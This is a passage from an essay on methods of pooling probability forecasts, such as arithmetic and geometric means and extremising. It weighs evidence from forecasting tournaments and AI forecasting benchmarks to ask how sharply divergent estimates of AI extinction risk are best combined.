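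The geometric mean can give a different total risk depending on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 1% and some other existential catastrophe 19%, while a second gives them 19% and 1%. Both put the total at 20%. With three outcomes (extinction, another existential catastrophe, or neither), the geometric method takes the geometric mean for each and rescales the results to add up to 100%. That gives each kind of catastrophe 4.9%, for a total of 9.8%. If the forecasters had been asked only for the probability of any existential catastrophe, the same method would have given 20%, which is what the arithmetic mean gives in both cases.

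The arithmetic mean's insensitivity to grouping is sometimes a drawback. In an example of Neyman's, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Each then thinks there is about a 50% chance that it is under the third. The arithmetic mean stays at about 50%, while the geometric approach gives about 95%, which is much more sensible. The geometric approach gives this answer only because the forecasts list the beds separately. If each person reported just the chance for the third bed, it would also give about 50%.

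No rule that treats people equally can have all the attractive properties. Neyman and Roughgarden cite a 1980 proof that weighted arithmetic means are the only rules with two of them: the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities people give that outcome, and the rule returns any answer that everyone shares. But the example of updating shows that an arithmetic mean with fixed weights conflicts with Bayes' rule unless one person gets all the weight. Extremising can change even an answer that everyone shares. If both forecasters say 20%, extremising by a factor of 1.29 gives 14% with a prior of 50%, and 39% with a prior of 1%.

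### What a wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues use a simulated betting game to measure the cost of using the wrong rule. In each round, a bettor divides her money between yes and no according to the pooled probability. When the forecasters have independent evidence, a bettor who averages their probabilities ends 100 rounds with about 1/478 as much money as one who adds their log-odds. When the forecasts describe alternative cases, adding log-odds is the wrong rule, and using it is almost as costly.

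The geometric mean of odds looks like the safer choice in these simulations, because it does only slightly worse than the arithmetic mean when the arithmetic mean is right, and somewhat better when adding is right. But the two means were usually close together. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the geometric mean is 57% and the arithmetic mean is 55%. For forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, they differ by a factor of six, so the simulations are little guide to how safe the geometric mean would be for AI risk.

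How much the choice of rule matters also depends on the decision. Tammet and colleagues consider a precaution that costs some fraction of the loss it would prevent. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is higher than that fraction. If the fraction is 50%, averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and adding log-odds always lead to the same choice for two forecasts, because all three results exceed 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. For a cheap precaution against AI risk, the rules can lead to different choices.

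| Cost of the precaution, as a share of the loss | Arithmetic mean (10%) | Geometric mean of odds (1.7%) | Extremised (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Take it | Don't | Don't |
| 1% | Take it | Take it | Don't |
| 0.1% | Take it | Take it | Take it |

The Brier score gives equal weight to every such threshold from 0% to 100%, but the three rules give different results only at thresholds between 0.5% and 10%. A good average Brier score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a rule suits rare disasters. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, puts much more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%.

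### Forecasters who share every consideration

The usual reason to extremise is that each forecaster knows something the others don't. If they have shared everything they know, the right factor is 1, which leaves the pooled estimate unchanged. The participants in the 2023 project came fairly close to sharing everything after weeks of exchanging arguments. They may still have had experience they couldn't put into words, but that seems a poor reason to lower their pooled estimate from 1.7% to 0.5%.

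Forecasters can also be too timid, and extremising would correct this even if they had the same evidence. Overconfident forecasters would need the opposite correction. To tell which group they are in, an analyst would need their record on similar questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

Without extremising, merging 0.12% and 20% gives about 10% or about 1.7%, depending on the kind of average. Tammet and colleagues' case of identical evidence doesn't show which average to use. Two people who reason correctly from the same evidence and the same prior give the same probability, so they couldn't give 0.12% and 20%, and every kind of average would return the probability they share.

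Averaging log-odds makes sense if both groups' medians are noisy estimates of one correct answer, with errors equally likely to go either way on the log-odds scale. The correct answer would then be near 1.7%, and each group's median odds would be wrong by a factor of about 14, in opposite directions. But taking each group's median would already have cancelled most random errors.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two ways of weighing the evidence is right and nobody knows which. This seems closer to the situation in 2023. The weights don't have to be equal, though. As in model averaging, each group's weight should be its chance of being right. Equal chances give 10%. An observer would get 1.7% only by giving the concerned group an 8% chance of being right, and 0.5% only by giving it a 2% chance. Someone who uses the geometric mean or extremises may have good reasons for trusting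 the sceptics that much more, but those reasons have to come from outside the pooling formula.

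## Which methods have done well in forecasting tournaments

Researchers have scored the main pooling rules on hundreds of forecasting questions, though nobody can score them on human extinction. Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The volunteers forecast, for example, whether Viktor Yanukovych would leave office as president of Ukraine before 10 May 2014.

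### The Good Judgment Project

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions, using forecasts from about 1,300 people. The extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median even without extremising. This test persuaded Sevilla to recommend the geometric mean of odds, although he later complained that the researchers had chosen the extremising factor in hindsight. An older experiment by David Seaver, with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. But its probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two usually give similar answers.

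Powell and colleagues dealt with hindsight by dividing their questions into ten parts. They fitted each adjustable rule to nine parts, scored it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had scored every part. They used 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters each, and 500 general knowledge statements that about 100 people had judged true or false. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

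| Rule | Geopolitical questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Mean of the middle fifth of forecasts | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Share of forecasters above 50% | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Extremised arithmetic mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the five best past forecasters | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Extremised mean, adjusted for skew | 0.046 | 0.098 |

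The best extremising factor for the geopolitical questions was about 3.4. With a reference point of 50%, this turns an average of 30% into about 5%. It worked because the crowd was usually right but underconfident. The arithmetic mean was on the correct side of 50% for about 91% of the questions, and in all those cases moving it further from 50% improves the score.

In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One is that each forecaster has only part of the available information. The other is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 2% can easily err upwards by ten points but can't err downwards by more than two, so errors near either limit pull the average towards the middle.

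The rule in the last row also adjusts for a small group that disagrees strongly with everyone else. If most forecasters say about 20% and a few say nearly 100%, the few may have learned something decisive. Such a group makes the distribution of forecasts lopsided, and the rule moves the combined forecast towards the group or away from it, depending on whether similar groups were right in the past. They tended to be right in both sets of questions. Powell and colleagues suggest having at least 30 resolved questions, with 30 forecasts each, before using the adjustment.

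The more accurate rules also tended to make larger errors when they were wrong. Powell and colleagues illustrate this with two calibrated forecasters. One always says 50% and scores 0.25 every time. The other says either 10% or 90%, scoring 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the tenth time. The second forecaster's average of 0.09 is much better than 0.25. But that average is most useful to someone who faces many questions and can tolerate an occasional large error, and someone estimating the risk of extinction is not in that position.

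### Metaculus and the argument over extremising

After Sevilla published his recommendation in 2021, a reader tested it on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A typical question had 78 forecasters. The reader scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts count more |
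|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

The geometric mean of odds again beat the arithmetic mean and the median. But the choice of formula changed the score by at most 0.008, while favouring recent forecasts improved every formula's score by at least 0.013. People who forecast later have seen more news, so an old forecast may be wrong because it is out of date.

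Extremising by a factor of 2.5 made almost no difference to the Brier score and clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Sevilla said this lowered his confidence in extremising. He then tried a factor of 1.5 on recent questions, and the extremised forecast scored best, which he said restored his confidence.

The reader who had run the first test was unconvinced. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor would always have improved them, so finding one is weak evidence that it would improve forecasts on the next hundred questions. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters had also become less underconfident, from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards. When the reader chose the factor using the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the results over roughly the last 200 questions were almost indistinguishable from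 those of the plain geometric mean of odds.

Extremising seems to correct the habits of a particular crowd at a particular time. Forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's volunteers needed a lot of it, while those from Metaculus forecasters, who can see each other's numbers, came to need very little. An analyst who doesn't know which of these groups a new crowd will resemble has no good reason to apply either group's extremising factor.

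### Equal weights and selected forecasters

Forecasting researchers have known for decades that a simple average with equal weights is hard to beat, even though some forecasters are better than others. Giving the better ones more weight often improves the forecast only slightly, even with ideal weights, and badly estimated weights can make it worse.

Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the first and 1.44 for the second. The best weights are 59% and 41%, which give an average with an error variance of 0.59. Equal weights are only slightly worse, at 0.61. But an analyst who estimates the weights from a short record might put 75% on the first forecaster, which would give a variance of 0.65, worse than if she had ignored the record and used equal weights.

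Selection helps when forecasters differ a lot and their track records are long. In the Good Judgment data, an equal average of the five people with the best past scores had a Brier score of 0.054, little more than half the whole crowd's. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested selection in a harder setting. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept only the best twenty or ten by some criterion, and compared the result with a pool of all thirty. The median generally did better than the mean because it was less sensitive to outliers. For the same reason, selection improved the mean more often than the median.

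The most useful criterion for selecting forecasters was their accuracy in the previous season, which had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. Selecting people by the quality of their written reasons also helped. Selecting individual forecasts by the reasons given for them helped little, even though those reasons were the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. The reasons were mostly useful for identifying bad forecasts, which already have little influence on a median.

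### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to measure the quality of about 55,000 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project. The model checked them for sixty patterns, such as using past cases to find a base rate, oversimplifying, and relying on gut feeling. A score built from these patterns had a correlation of 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season.

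Forecasters who used comparison classes tended to be more accurate, while those who relied on an inside view tended to be less accurate. This supports the sceptics' preference for precedents, at least on questions about geopolitics. The finding is only a correlation, though, and good forecasters may use comparison classes because they already know which ones fit.

The other pattern, breaking a question into parts and estimating each one, appeared in fewer than 1% of the explanations, so Karvetski and colleagues dropped it from the analysis. The participant who remembered the project's top forecasters multiplying the probabilities of stages may still be right, because half of the explanations had 35 words or fewer and people don't write down all their arithmetic. But these explanations, one of the largest collections of their kind, can't show whether multiplying probabilities this way makes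 forecasters more accurate.

People are not very good at recognising sound reasoning when they read it. In the project's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of about 5,000 explanations. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (measured by the square root of the word count) and only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Someone who finds a long essay about AI risk convincing should probably allow for the effect of its length, whichever side the essay takes.

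### Combining language models

Language models make these tests easy to repeat, because one model can answer the same question many times. Murphy found that his forecasting system became more accurate as he averaged more of its runs, up to five. Averaging the log-odds was slightly better than averaging the probabilities. In early tests, he also had another model write a final forecast from the reasoning in every run, but this did worse than a simple mean.

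Combining forecasts from different models can help more than combining repeated runs of one model. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models could match a stronger one, using 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. The forecasters in each group had more than 1,000 questions in common. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model, and in all 16, at least one pair came within 5% of its Brier score. The groups averaged about 70 such pairs each, so part of this success may come from having many pairs to choose from.

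Peng and colleagues learned the weights from separate training data and found that doing so mattered. They had far more data per forecaster than most people who pool human estimates, so this finding doesn't contradict the case for equal weights. Adding a third or fourth model did not reliably improve the result.

Larger teams can forecast worse than smaller ones. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared AI bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 shared questions, taking the median of each team's answers on yes-or-no questions. A score of zero means the bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as team size increased from ten to about 50.

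Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best bots in the summer tournament scored −0.26, nearly level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Taking the median protects a pooled forecast against a few bad forecasters, but not against a majority of them. So a survey of AI risk doesn't become more reliable just because more people answer it.

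### Where AI forecasters stand

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The leading system, from the company Cassi, ranked above that median on the market questions.

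Cassi's system uses several of the methods in dispute. It breaks each question into smaller ones to guide its searches, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model study their reasoning before giving a final answer. That last step resembles one that did not help Murphy, so the details probably matter a lot. Nobody has published a test that shows how much each part contributes.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but it also cites randomised trials from the original project in which teams consistently beat individuals. A reader of an earlier ForecastBench announcement complained of the opposite bias, because the benchmark compares a single AI system with the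 median of a human crowd. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The market questions also show how much a forecaster gains by starting from other people's combined view. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* how well someone would do by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

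On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Most of the models' accuracy on these questions therefore came from the crowd they were supposed to compete with. People forecasting human extinction have no comparable price to start from, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

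### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a direct test, because the same people forecast both short-term events and the risk of extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

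Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public were much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile.

Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the medians did slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

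These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would also be right about human extinction in every year before it happened. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing from the rule's good record on such questions about whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

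Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on four tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal performance in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
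| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent evidence, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But all four depend on the same improvement in language models, so the true factor could be closer to the 2 to 4 that each result provides alone.

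Forecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts were further off on both questions, so someone who assumed in advance that experts understand technology better would have been right about AI but wrong about climate.

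Accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term risks, so there was no shared estimate for everyone else to move towards. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy was measured on 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so the results could easily miss a modest relationship. But they give no support to choosing between estimates of 0.12% and 20% by comparing forecasters' accuracy scores.

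### When everyone errs in the same direction

The Olympiad forecasts show a limit of pooling. The arithmetic mean of 2.3% and 8.6% is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.5%. Extremising the latter by a factor of 1.5, which pushes it away from 50%, gives 1.0%. Each step towards the rules that did best in the Good Judgment Project would have made this forecast less accurate. An ordinary average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if both are far too low, no choice of weights can fix the result.

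Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and the superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that figure by July.

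Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, but he also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. By September, models had reached 94%.

A pooled forecast that relied mostly on company leaders would have done well, but few analysts would have chosen those weights in advance, because the leaders had a financial interest in sounding optimistic. The case for weighting them heavily is stronger now, but only for forecasts of progress, because predicting revenue growth takes different knowledge from predicting whether people will keep control of advanced AI.

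Underestimating AI progress also doesn't directly mean underestimating the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the risk of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With those answers, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80% increases the overall risk from 3.6% to 8.4%. That increase is substantial but tiny compared with the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023, whose odds of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 200.

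### From tournament questions to AI risk

Tournament organisers prefer questions that resolve within months, so they can learn which forecasters are accurate and which formula works. The extremising factor of 3.4, the choice of the five best forecasters and the weights for language models all came from questions with known answers. An analyst estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to borrow those settings from another subject.

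Borrowing extremising factors from forecasting tournaments can produce absurd results. Extremising the arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% by a factor of 3.4, with a reference point of 50%, gives 0.06%, which is lower than the median sceptic's estimate. With a reference point of 1%, the same factor gives 97%. This factor performed well on hundreds of real questions, but most of those questions had mid-range forecasts from forecasters who each had different information.

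The tests also contain very few forecasts as low as the sceptics'. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities from 1% to 99%, and Murphy's system can't submit anything below 2%. That limit barely affects its score on an ordinary benchmark. If the right probability is 0.12% and the event doesn't happen, answering 2% adds only about 0.0004 to the Brier score. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but a price of 3% is still far from 0.12%, and forecasts of 3% and 0.12% get almost the same Brier score.

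A suitable test would need many unrelated questions on which well-informed people disagree as widely as the two groups did in 2023, with one side near 0.12% and the other near 20%. If the events on such questions happened 1.7% of the time, as the geometric mean of odds implies, the results of about 50 questions would typically favour 1.7% over the arithmetic mean's 10% by 20 to 1. Telling 1.7% from the 0.5% that mild extremising gives would take about 340 questions. The Good Judgment Project had enough questions for either comparison, but they were unsuitable because about a fifth of the events happened.

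Researchers could build such a collection from rare events with short deadlines, such as coups in particular countries, large earthquakes or the sudden failure of big companies. The results would show how to combine very different estimates of small risks. They would not address the possibility that forecasters share a mistaken picture of how advanced AI systems will behave, which may matter most for AI. People who forecast coups can correct such a mistake after seeing a few coups.

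The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1.
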